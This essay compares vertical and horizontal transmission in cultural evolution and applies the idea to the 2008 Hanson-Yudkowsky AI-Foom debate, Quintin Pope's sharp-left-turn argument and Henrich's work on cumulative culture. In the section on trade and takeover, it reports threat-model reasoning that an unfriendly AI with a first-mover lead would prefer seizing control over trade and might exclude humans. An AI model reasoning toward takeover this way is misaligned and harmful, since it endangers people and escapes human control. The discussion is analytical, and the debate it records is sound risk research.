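# Vertical and horizontal transmission in evolutionary analogies for AI and technology

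## Descent within a lineage and borrowing between lineages

Two peoples, species or companies may share a trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor, or because one got it from the other. Scholars of evolution call the first route vertical transmission and the second horizontal transmission, and since the nineteenth century they have argued over how much of history each one explains. The debate now includes technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers who compare technical progress with evolution assume that an improvement stays within the lineage where it arose (a line of ancestors and descendants, such as a species, a language family or a product line), while others assume that it soon spreads to other lineages. This assumption affects their predictions, especially about whether one AI developer could pull far ahead of the rest.

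### Parents, teachers and peers

The terms come from epidemiology, where an infection can pass from mother to child or between other members of a population. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman built their 1981 book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, a set of mathematical models of how beliefs and skills spread, around the same distinction. Their successors use three terms, which Acerbi, Mesoudi and Smolla define in *Vertical and horizontal transmission* by who does the teaching. Transmission is vertical when people learn from their parents, horizontal when they learn from their own generation, and oblique when they learn from older people other than their parents, such as schoolteachers. Mesoudi notes in *Vertical and horizontal cultural transmission* that the line between oblique and horizontal is blurred because real generations overlap.

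People often say that culture changes faster than genes because it can spread horizontally. Acerbi and his co-authors tested this with a simple model in which a new trait starts out rare. Children copy their parents if both have the trait or both lack it, and a child whose parents differ takes the new trait with probability *b*. If *p* is the share of people who have the trait, *p* increases by (2*b* − 1) × *p* × (1 − *p*) each generation. When *b* is 0.6 and the trait is rare, the share of people who have it grows by about a fifth each generation.

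In the horizontal version, each person without the trait looks at *n* peers and has an independent chance *g* of copying each peer who has it. While the trait is rare, its share grows by roughly *n* × *g* per generation. With *g* at 0.1, the share again grows by about a fifth per generation with two peers, and by about half with five. The simulations, which began with the trait in 1 per cent of 5,000 people, agreed with these estimates. Two peers spread the trait about as fast as two parents did, and five peers spread it faster. Peers therefore speed up the spread only because a person can have any number of them but just two parents.

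### The same words at two levels

Scholars apply "vertical" and "horizontal" to whole lineages as well as to individuals, but with a different meaning. A trait passes vertically from a lineage to its descendant lineages, and horizontally, or by "borrowing", between lineages that have already separated.

The history of a group of populations can be tree-like even when children learn little from their parents, although anthropologists have often expected tree-like histories wherever children learn mainly from their parents. Suppose that a people settles two islands and the two groups then lose contact. On each island the young learn canoe-building from friends and older craftsmen, and hardly at all from their parents. A better hull spreads across the first island within a few years but never reaches the second. When some of the first islanders move to a third island, they take the hull with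 them. Almost none of the learning was vertical, yet the history of the three islands is a tree, because people on different islands did not learn from each other.

Charles Darwin described a case of this kind in *The Descent of Man* (1871), in a passage that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould quoted in a 1983 review for The New York Review of Books. One clever member of a tribe invents a snare or a weapon. The others imitate him out of self-interest, and if the invention matters enough, the tribe will "increase in number, spread and supplant other tribes". In Darwin's account, the invention passes from peer to peer within the tribe, but it becomes more common beyond that only because the tribe grows and replaces others, not because other tribes copy it.

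Lineages can also mix through vertical learning alone. If every child learned only from its parents, but some parents had married in from another island, those parents would bring foreign designs and pass them on to their children. Likewise, how freely engineers at one firm copy from each other has no bearing on whether rival firms get the result.

Telling descent from borrowing first requires deciding what counts as a lineage, which is difficult because a culture may not hold together as a unit as well as a species of mammal does. *The Pleasures and Perils of Darwinizing Culture (with phylogenies)* (Gray, Greenhill and Ross, 2007) uses a scale of four possibilities from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and his colleagues. At one end, a culture is tightly integrated and descends as a whole. In the second case, a core of linked traditions descends together, while people borrow freely at the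 edges. In the third, some traits stay together but there is no core, and in the last, a culture is only a collection of short-lived pieces. Gray, Greenhill and Ross think evidence has to settle the question case by case. That seems right, and it means that a society's grammar can have a tree-like history even if its cooking has a tangled one.

### One borrowed trait on a tree

This example shows how borrowing leaves evidence. An ancestral people with none of the four traits below splits in two. One half later splits into A and B, and the other into C and D.

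| Trait | A | B | C | D | Actual history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrigger canoe | yes | yes | no | no | Arose in the ancestor of A and B |
| Bark cloth | yes | yes | no | no | Arose in the ancestor of A and B |
| Stone oven | no | no | yes | yes | Arose in the ancestor of C and D |
| Slit drum | no | yes | yes | no | Arose in B; C borrowed it |

A researcher who sees only the yeses and noes can try to infer a phylogenetic tree, a branching diagram of descent, by looking for the tree that needs the fewest changes. The true tree needs five. The canoe, the cloth and the oven need one each, and the drum needs two because B and C are on different branches and must each gain it separately. A tree that pairs B with C needs seven changes, one for the drum and two for each of the other traits. A tree that pairs A with C and B with D needs eight.

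The method picks the right tree here, but the drum doesn't fit it, and no other tree can explain all four traits with a single origin each. Adding one link from B to C turns the true tree into a network in which every trait arises once. Biologists call this rejoining of branches reticulation, and a tree is a network without it.

The method still finds the true tree because three traits were inherited and only one was borrowed. If C had borrowed four traits from B, all with the drum's pattern, the true tree would need eleven changes and the false one ten, so the method would pick the false one. It would also give no warning, since standard programs print a tree even when the data are far from tree-like, as Gray and colleagues concede to their critics.

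They also give a real example with the same pattern. Words for "three" in the Indo-European languages fit the family tree of those languages, but words for "animal" do not, because English borrowed its word from French, which is on another branch, and lost the older Germanic one. They need one transfer and two extinctions to fit both words inside the language tree.

The pattern alone does not prove borrowing. B and C might have invented the drum independently, or all four peoples might have inherited it from an earlier common ancestor, with A and D losing it later. The American anthropologist Kroeber (1931), in *Historical Reconstruction of Culture Growths and Organic Evolution*, compared the details of similar cultural traits to judge whether they had a common source. The Aztec game of patolle and the Hindu game of pachisi both use two-sided lots, a cross-shaped circuit and the killing of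 overtaken counters, and he thought so many specific matches made a strong case for a common source. The Aztec-Maya and Southeast Asian calendars share little beyond the idea of combining two cycles, which he counted as weak evidence. He also warned that finding the same arrow-release in two places means little, because there are only a few ways to let go of a bowstring.

The amount borrowed also varies. English took the word "taboo" from Tongan, and Gray and colleagues note that this changed almost nothing else in the language. The kava ceremony seems to have spread from Polynesia to Micronesia as a package that included the plant, its preparation and the drinking rituals. In the most extreme cases, lineages merge. Michif, a language of Canada, combines the vocabulary and grammar of French and Cree so thoroughly that neither can be considered its sole parent.

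### Trees, waves and branches that rejoin

Linguists used family trees before biologists did. According to Kressing and Krischel's *Lateral and vertical transfer in biology, linguistics and anthropology* (2013), eighteenth-century naturalists typically drew networks, such as the Comte de Buffon's 1755 diagram of dog breeds. The German linguist August Schleicher published an early language tree in 1853, six years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and had probably seen a similar drawing of the Slavonic languages by František Čelakovský. The only figure in Darwin's book was a branching tree. In it, he argued that a perfect pedigree of mankind would also give the best classification of the world's languages.

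In 1872 Johannes Schmidt challenged the tree model of language descent with what linguists call the wave theory. He proposed that a new feature of speech starts in one place and spreads outward, weakening with distance, so that neighbouring languages can come to resemble each other whatever their ancestry. The Balkan languages are the standard example. Romanian, Bulgarian, Greek and Albanian belong to four different subgroups of Indo-European but share grammatical features, as the Swedish scholar Johann Thunmann had noticed a century before Schmidt. Kressing and Krischel complain that historians of ideas have neglected such alternatives, which are about as old as the tree model.

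Words that spread in waves between dialects can leave a pattern that looks like a tree, so a good fit to a tree is weaker evidence of descent than it seems. Murawaki (2015), in *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact*, simulated dialects that never split. They all started with the same words, occasionally coined new ones, and otherwise took words from their neighbours, with larger populations having more influence. He ran the simulation for 1,000 steps over 100 basic concepts and applied standard tree-building methods to the results. Some of the simulated groups looked tree-like. The resemblance came from the map, because a large central dialect surrounded by small ones that exchange words only with it already forms a tree. Murawaki suspects that something similar produced a published tree of Japanese dialects, which shows repeated splits over the past 500 years with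 no mass migration to explain them.

Anthropologists took up the contrast in the twentieth century. In his 1931 article, Kroeber rejected the comparison of a culture to an organism. He wrote that cultures are composites of old and new, native and foreign elements, and so are more like the fauna of a region, whose species come from many places. He argued that even if the Aztecs played a game of Hindu origin, most of Middle American civilisation could still have developed locally, so judging a culture's origins requires weighing all its elements.

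Kroeber's best-known statement of the point is a drawing of two trees in the 1948 edition of his textbook *Anthropology*. The branches of the tree of life only divide, while those of the tree of culture divide and then grow together again.

In *An Urchin in the Storm* (1987), Gould wrote that in biology, "once lineages become separate, they cannot amalgamate", apart from hybrids, which he thought very rare among animals. In culture, he argued, an artisan may be able to copy a major achievement of another people, such as the wheel or the snowshoe, after five minutes with it. Four years later, in *Bully for Brontosaurus*, he called transmission across lineages perhaps the major source of cultural change. Gray and colleagues quote both passages. They accept what he said about culture but call his biology naïve, because bacteria commonly pass genes to organisms that are not their offspring and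 separate species do interbreed.

Gould's examples also suit his argument because they are easy to copy. Anyone who picks up a snowshoe can see how to make another, but people who borrow kava must also learn how to prepare it, which they can't tell from the root. Even when borrowing is possible in principle, it may be slow, partial or difficult.

The contrast matters for forecasts about AI because it determines whether developers who fall behind can catch up. Under descent alone, an advance spreads only as its holders grow and displace everyone else, as Darwin's tribe did, and an early lead can become permanent. If rivals can borrow the advance, they can stay in the race, and the leader keeps only what they have not yet copied. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2008. Hanson expected advances to spread among rivals, while Yudkowsky expected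 that one project might keep them to itself.

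## The 2008 debate on whether AI advances would spread to rivals

In late 2008, on their shared blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether AI advances would spread to rivals. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts as chapters, with some of their comments on each other's posts. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in ability once an AI can improve its own design.

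Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that it would carry almost unprecedented risk. They differed most over whether a single hand-written AI might go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Much of the debate was about whether others would copy an AI's improvements along the way, because it could get that far ahead only if they failed to.

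### Why chimpanzees did not keep up

Yudkowsky's essay *Surprised by Brains*, posted on 23 November 2008, is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the first humans but have never seen an intelligence. The Believer expects brains with language to design complex machines far faster than natural selection can. The Skeptic asks why only hominids should manage this, arguing that chimpanzees split from the hominid line just a few million years ago and share 95 per cent of its genome, so they ought to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The Skeptic adds that even if chimpanzees were worse at everything, hominids would still gain by trading with them. This argument relies on Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both profit from trade even when one of them is better at producing every good.

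The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return is worth, so hominids will build on each other's ideas without chimpanzees. The reader knows that the Believer is right. Two lineages with a recent common ancestor started out nearly equal, and the one that fell behind gained almost nothing from the other's progress.

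The Believer does not know what caused the gap but offers several guesses, such as a critical threshold in the nature of thought. A day later, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggested a chain of events in which each step made the next more likely. In his account, skill at modelling other minds led to better self-modelling, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He called this an unoriginal guess. Others trace the human leap to a new way of passing on knowledge.

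He had already described a purer case of descent without borrowing. Everything now alive descends from the first self-copying molecule on Earth. When it appeared, no other process was producing better designs, so its descendants had nothing else to exchange improvements with.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to pull ahead in a similar way. An AI that can do AI research can rewrite its own design, and the new version will be better at making the next rewrite. He compared this loop to the atomic pile that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in a pile grows if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies away if *k* is below 1. Fermi's first critical reaction had a *k* of 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have died away. On this view, two AI projects that were almost equally good could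 have very different futures if just one of them had crossed the threshold.

When a reader asked how the parable differed from a surface analogy, Yudkowsky answered that it was one, adding, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." In another comment he said that he had chosen the analogy using knowledge it did not contain, and that its main purpose was to counter absurdity bias, the habit of rejecting an idea because it sounds ridiculous. Another reader objected that the parable showed that radical change was possible, but not that it was probable. Similarly, the chimpanzees show what happens to a lineage that cannot copy its rival, but not whether AI developers would be unable to copy theirs.

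### Hanson's argument from leakage

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to make a set of tools that improve one another and to keep the main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and gave the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand professionals. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

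*Friendliness Factors* lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor in a field will outdo the rest. A lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when firms need each other's products, when they share standards, and when leaked information lets competitors copy whoever is doing best.

In Hanson's account, our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, and humans left the other animals far behind, but the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads. He attributed the vast early leads mainly to "the enormous difficulty of leaking innovation info across those boundaries", whereas farmers and industrialists could not stop their neighbours from learning. Hanson therefore accepted Yudkowsky's examples but drew a different lesson from them, that they were extreme because borrowing was almost impossible.

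He applied the argument to brain emulations, or "ems", which are working computer copies of scanned human brains and the kind of AI he thought would come first. He expected news of a success to attract enormous investment. Since he could not imagine many different ways to build an em, he doubted that the first project could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He thought its owners might make trillions of dollars but would not rule the world.

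Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, objected that companies often keep technical secrets for months and armies for much longer, and that a project could staff itself with copies of one loyal person. Hanson answered that he had never said secrets could not be kept, only that human projects leak far more than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but a project could leak a thousand times more than early humans did and still keep its most important method secret for a year.

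### The exchange under the essay

Hanson's first comment on *Surprised by Brains* applied this argument to the parable. He wrote that species boundaries are hard barriers to useful genetic information, so when early humans stumbled on key improvements to the brain, these had almost no way of reaching chimpanzees and could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations spread by imitation and communication as well as by displacement. Differences in language, culture and technical standards often slow this spread, but enough still gets through to have limited the relative gains of whoever was first. Hanson thought the key question was what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

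Yudkowsky said he was shocked that Hanson thought the ordinary economics of growth applied to improvements in intelligence, as if Engelbart's mouse were comparable to a bigger prefrontal cortex. Unlike a mouse, a bigger cortex is not something other people can adopt. Yudkowsky thought the answer to Hanson's question was obvious. The AI would gain mostly from rewriting its "brainware", the machinery of its thought, and to a lesser extent from better hardware. He thought AIs were unlikely to develop an economy in which they shared such improvements. Even if they did, humans could not install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. Upgrading humans this way would take technology so advanced that the AI could use the same resources to build a much better brain from scratch.

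He then extended the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans could now deliberately move genes into chimpanzees, which would be horizontal transfer across the species boundary. But this ability had required a very large technological lead, and by then humans had already won the competition between the two species.

Hanson was not satisfied, and said he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue this very point clearly. He imagined a society like ours that also contained one or more AIs and perhaps some brain emulations, and asked why an innovation that one AI discovered would not soon spread to the others. He also asked why an unfriendly AI would use its innovations for war rather than trade.

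By this stage Hanson was asking why an improvement would not pass from one AI to another, while Yudkowsky had mostly explained why it would not pass from AIs to people. A reader suggested at the time that Yudkowsky's point was about humans and would hold even if innovations did spread between AIs. The two positions are compatible, because every AI might keep up with its rivals while all of them left humans behind, much as human societies have copied one another's inventions without benefiting chimpanzees.

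### Whether AIs could adopt each other's improvements

Ten days later, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky directly addressed Hanson's question. He imagined two AIs that both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further thoughts on it, so one AI's thoughts are in effect written in a language the other cannot read. He thought this would happen even if they ran the same source code, and would be worse if their designs differed.

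His evidence was the AI research of the day. A programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games but could not buy learned content and add it to a new system. It was easier to start from examples and repeat the learning. The designs he had seen at conferences on general AI were so different that he could hardly imagine any two of them exchanging learned content. Improvements to code would face the same obstacle, since an AI could change its own program much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI that runs on a different one.

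Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. Programmers might deliberately build a family of AIs that could share advances within their own "code-clade", but not with other lineages. Very sophisticated AIs might also understand an improvement well enough to translate it into their own design. But an AI with that much understanding could do AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have begun by then.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that the variety Yudkowsky saw was normal in a young technology. New inventions first appear in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then converge on a standard. People who keep to odd standards tend to lose out. AI researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible because they were more interested in writing papers, but commercial software firms try much harder to match standards and share sources. He thought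 a community of developers might form around Cyc, a project to give computers a huge store of common-sense knowledge, but said that it might not. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, treats Cyc as a clear point against him.

Hanson's argument draws on broader evidence than Yudkowsky's, because many technologies have converged in the way he describes. Yudkowsky was generalising from a field in which AI systems had learned little that anyone would want to borrow. But products on the market take years to converge, and Yudkowsky's scenario required only that advances not spread to rivals during the takeoff.

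They also disagreed about what rival projects could borrow from each other. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many small things it has learned. He argued that if AIs improve mainly by adding content under common standards, the whole industry may grow very fast, but it is hard to see one project leaving the others behind. To win through architecture alone, a project would need a long series of insights, each powerful enough to help it find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times. Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough, and he saw no evidence that such a series existed. In his closing list of positions, Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight.

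In a comment under *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky set out when sharing would and would not matter:

- If progress is smooth enough, nobody takes everything, whether or not participants share.
- If it is somewhat steep, a participant can pull ahead by compound interest when nobody shares, but sharing keeps the leader from dominating.
- If there are sudden cliffs, or if progress is hard to share, one participant may be able to take over even after everyone has tried to trade improvements.

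He thought that molecular nanotechnology probably belonged to the middle case and AI to the last. He also pointed out that a participant could leave a sharing agreement, keep watching everyone else's open work, and keep its own discoveries private. This complicates Hanson's argument, because leakage helps those behind only if the leader's discoveries leak too, and a secretive leader can learn more from open rivals than they learn from it. Hanson replied that almost any technology becomes a winner-take-all contest if people expect it to be one, so Yudkowsky needed a separate reason for thinking AI was special.

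### Trade, takeover and the position of humans

Yudkowsky answered Hanson's question about trade with a simple calculation. If sharing technology and trading were worth 10 units to an unfriendly AI, and taking over the universe were worth 1,000, an AI with a decisive first-mover advantage would choose to take over. The numbers are invented, but at that ratio the AI would break even with only a 1 per cent chance of success, assuming a failed attempt left it with nothing. Rivals with similar technology could lower its chance of success, so the calculation depends on whether advances spread.

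Hanson expected property and law to restrain AIs just as they restrain people. In *Wrapping Up*, he argued that ems would have good reason not to exterminate humans, because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among ems. Yudkowsky called this the weak point in Hanson's case. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans, and that AIs with no built-in concern for people could easily agree to cut humans out. He had earlier compared humans in such an economy to a country in which nobody can invest and which cannot adopt any new technology. Hanson answered that it would be far from easy to exterminate one class of property owners while keeping the institutions intact.

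*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a later reply to Hanson, develops Yudkowsky's side of the debate. People have often violated property rights when the gains were large enough, as when farmers took land from nomads by force. AIs would gain less from robbing one another because they could get most of the same benefit by sharing improvements, and humans cannot share in that way. If this is right, free borrowing among AIs would make peace between them easier but give them no reason to extend it to humans. The leakage Hanson describes protects rival developers but does little for everyone else, who would have to depend on the law or on the AIs' values.

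### Displacement and borrowing in one equation

A small model shows how the two ways of spreading combine. It is an illustration with invented rates and estimates nothing about real AI. Let *p* be the share of lineages that hold some advance. Lineages that hold it grow in number relative to the others at a yearly rate *s*, the rate of displacement. The others also copy it at a rate *b*, the rate of borrowing, multiplied by the share of lineages from which they can copy. Then

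*dp/dt* = (*s* + *b*) × *p* × (1 − *p*)

An advance takes ln(99)/(*s* + *b*), or about 4.6/(*s* + *b*), to spread from 1 per cent of lineages to 50 per cent. Displacement accounts for a fraction *s*/(*s* + *b*) of the spread.

| Displacement (*s*) | Borrowing (*b*) | Time from 1% to 50% | Part due to displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 230 years | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 115 years | 50% |
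| 0.02 | 0.5 | 9 years | 4% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 months | 91% |

With no borrowing, the advance spreads as it did in Darwin's account of the inventive tribe, or among humans and chimpanzees. Hanson's picture of human history is closer to the third row, where the advance reaches half of all lineages in 9 years, almost entirely by borrowing rather than by its first holders displacing the rest. The last row has the same rate of borrowing, but displacement is 250 times faster, so borrowing hardly matters. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about the outcome even if AI developers leak as much as other firms do, provided the leader can expand fast enough compared with the rate of leaking.

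In every row the share rises along the same S-shaped curve, and only the time scale differs. Stretching the 9-year curve by a factor of 26 gives the 230-year one. An observer therefore cannot tell which process is at work from the curve's shape, or from its speed unless one of the two rates is already known. The observer has to follow individual lineages and see whether those that began without the advance died out or acquired it.

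The model also follows only one advance, whereas a self-improving AI would produce many. If a rival copies everything the leader does with a six-month delay, and AI ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. In a live debate in 2011, Hanson conceded that if one project speeds up and everything else stays the same, it is more likely to end up alone in front.

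A slower takeoff gives outsiders more time to copy the AI or intervene. Near the end of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky said that his argument would still carry weight if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if others could see the AI after the first year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

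### How each man has restated his view

The 2011 debate took place at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson argued that if a team has thirty insights its competitors lack, they probably have thirty that it lacks, and with leaks in both directions its overall advantage may be small. A single insight that mattered more than all the others would be more likely to give one team a clear lead. Yudkowsky replied that organisations can keep more secrets if they are willing to devote resources to secrecy, as the US National Security Agency does. He also returned to his fallback position that even if no one project took the lead, people with biological brains that could not be upgraded would be left behind.

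Hanson made stronger claims for sharing in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013). He argued that growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. All three changes seemed to him to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and each spread its gains more equally than the one before. On his account, a lineage that kept its advances to itself would cut itself off from the main source of growth.

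Yudkowsky published a technical report on the intelligence explosion in the same year. According to the outline in *New report*, one section is about whether to expect a "local" foom, in one project, or a "global" one that takes in the whole economy. Hanson still held his position in 2014, when he responded to the book *Superintelligence* with the post *I Still Don't Get Foom*. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists this post among the sequels. Hanson later wrote a research proposal to spend three years analysing a "multipolar" scenario, with many powerful AIs or developers, in which AI grows out of a fairly steady accumulation of software.

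In October 2017 Yudkowsky found new support in AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. He argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that on Hanson's view a single laboratory should not pull far ahead, because its system would need many components that a whole market had developed and other companies could also buy. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than such a system. If nobody else could build one, he wrote, it was because Google had special chips that were not generally available, or because DeepMind was unusually skilled at using existing ideas, or both. Hanson replied that one capable system built mainly around one simple tool is little evidence of how complex a general AI would have to be.

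In 2008, Yudkowsky relied on the claim that AIs would be too different to use each other's improvements. The two barriers he named in 2017 were of another kind. The design he described then was made from published ideas, and a rival with the right chips and staff could presumably copy it. Such barriers can last for years, but money and hiring can overcome them.

Yudkowsky has since also changed his mind about part of the mechanism. He says events have gone even further in his direction than he argued against Hanson, because surprisingly simple architectures can produce systems that generalise and improve quickly with more computing power. He therefore thinks that abilities could grow fast well before any foom, without the self-improvement he once considered necessary, and that AI might stay for a time at an interesting level short of superintelligence. This supports his expectation of rapid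 progress but weakens his old case against borrowing, since simpler designs are easier to copy.

Hanson still expects a dramatic change, but across the whole economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical response to one of his more recent summaries, quotes him as saying that within the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade. After that, it may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

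Yudkowsky has meanwhile put the danger to humans first. His book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that Aaronson (2026), announcing a talk by Soares, describes as self-explanatory. The title's claim makes no exception for several developers building it at once.

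## Whether the human leap came from a new way of passing on knowledge

The 2008 debate did not settle what put humans ahead of chimpanzees. If individual brains crossed some threshold of ability, an AI might cross a similar one. But the decisive change may have been that each generation began to inherit much more of what the last one had learned. Most of that learning passes vertically or obliquely, from older people to younger ones. On this view, the human case suggests a sudden jump in AI only if something also limits how AI systems pass on what they learn, and someone could remove that limit.

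### Pope's argument from lost learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope used this view to argue against forecasts about AI that are based on evolution. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad rise in an AI's abilities that its developers' safety methods don't keep up with.

Pope starts with a generation of animals. Each animal learns throughout its life, but its learning dies with it. Some animals leave more offspring than others, which slightly changes how common various genes are. In Pope's account, the next generation receives only that small change. The genes pass on very little information, because they reflect how well an animal reproduced and not what it learned.

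Humans also learn and die, but first they pass some of their knowledge to the young. Pope estimates how much difference this makes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years, while the genes go through one round of selection. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes do. Counting a brain adjustment and a round of selection as equal steps is crude, but even if one round of selection were worth a thousand adjustments, culture would still be about 100 times as fast.

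Brains could therefore have improved smoothly for millions of years with little visible result, until learning began to accumulate across generations. Pope thinks this explains the human leap without any sudden improvement in the brain.

He then asks whether AI developers waste learning on the same scale. To copy natural selection, they would have to start a huge number of learning programs from scratch, run each for billions of steps, then make one small change to the starting design and delete everything else. They do nothing like this, because the best use anyone has found for a computing budget is to train one large model. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, did use 10 to 40 times as much computing for its inner learning process as for the outer one that adjusted it. Later researchers removed almost all the inner process and got about the same performance.

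Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more computing than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier training runs together would equal only about 11 per cent of the newest, so reusing that work would help but not transform the rate of progress.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen, either because AIs speed up AI research or because they keep improving the data they train on. He finds the second more worrying, because a model gets its values mostly from its data. The second is also more like human culture, though he expects the improvement to stall in new fields unless the AIs can run experiments.

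### What animals already passed on

Pope overstates how much animals lose. Young animals of many species learn by watching their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when a monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another monkey make it. Neuroscientists dispute what these "mirror neurons" are for, but monkeys plainly have some means of learning from each other. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* reviews evidence that learned traditions help other species forage and avoid predators, and may also have shaped their brains.

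A simple calculation shows how such a channel can exist for millions of years without producing a civilisation. If each generation discovers an amount *L* for itself and keeps a fraction *r* of what the previous one knew, its knowledge levels off at *L*/(1 − *r*), which is 2*L* when *r* is 0.5 and 10*L* when *r* is 0.9. If knowledge also helps people make discoveries, so that each unit of it yields a further *g* units per generation, it levels off only if *r* + *g* is below 1, and otherwise grows without limit. With *g* at 0.06, a species that keeps 90 per cent of its knowledge levels off at 25*L*, while one that keeps 95 per cent gains at least 1 per cent every generation, indefinitely.

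This is the same kind of threshold as in Fermi's atomic pile, except that a population crosses it rather than a single mind. The main part of Pope's account can still hold, since culture could make the difference even if animals don't lose everything at death. But the calculation doesn't show what raised *r* or *g* in humans. Better memory, larger groups or language could have done it. If the change depended on one specific invention, such as the use of symbols, early humans may have had a wide enough channel long before they had much to send through it. In that case, AI developers might come upon an equally specific invention.

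That uncertainty weakens Pope's most sweeping conclusion. He argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and it doesn't apply to AI, we should not use evolution in AI forecasts, even as an illustration. To explain why, he imagines a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers have nothing to learn when those cars explode.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since the mechanism is never exactly the same. One defence of the example, in the discussion of that response, is that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes. That is true, and Pope's conditional is reasonable. But we can't tell whether its first condition holds, because nobody yet understands the human leap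 well enough to say that its cause is absent from AI.

### Henrich on culture and brains

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has worked out in much more detail how culture could have driven the leap. He studies cumulative culture, knowledge that grows because each generation builds on what it learned from others. In 2025 he discussed the evidence with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*.

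Some European explorers starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. They had modern human brains and some modern equipment but lacked the local knowledge. In one Australian case their camels escaped, and central Australia now has many feral camels. The camels could find water by smell and tolerate poisonous plants. Henrich says humans have lost much of the ability to detoxify food and are now worse at it than chimpanzees, because people detoxify food by following recipes.

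Bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, shows that people can pass on a practice they barely understand. Rinsing the root improves the taste but leaves enough poison to cause harm over the years. South American peoples developed a long process that makes it safe. When the plant reached Africa, people began eating it without the full process and became ill. As with kava, the plant was easier to adopt than the method of preparing it. Henrich thinks that safe recipes spread because people copied healthier and more successful families, without knowing which of their habits mattered.

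Foragers also take a long time to learn their skills. Male hunters peak physically in their early twenties, but the best hunters in a community are usually between 36 and 40. When researchers questioned Hadza bowmen in Tanzania, the bowmen could explain some of a bow's mechanics but not the importance of compression in the wood, and they had never tried making a bow differently.

These cases show that humans depend on inherited knowledge. They don't show that a chimpanzee could use the same knowledge, and Henrich thinks brains mattered too. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that culture and genes drove each other. As useful knowledge accumulated, natural selection favoured brains that were better at learning it, and those brains let more knowledge accumulate. Over about two million years, the human lineage gained 56 billion neurons, childhood grew longer, and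 women began to live well past menopause. Henrich and Muthukrishna think the extra neurons were mainly for learning from others and teaching them, not for solving problems alone.

The feedback is hard to start. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and if nobody nearby knows much, an animal does better using its brain to work things out by itself. But if nobody learns from others, knowledge never builds up. Henrich suggests that several conditions came together two or three million years ago. The climate was changing too fast for genes to keep up, but slowly enough for parents' knowledge to stay useful. Our ancestors lived on the ground and had hands suited to tools. Predators may have forced them into groups of perhaps a few hundred, which made it more likely that someone nearby was doing something worth copying. He admits that nobody is sure how large the groups were.

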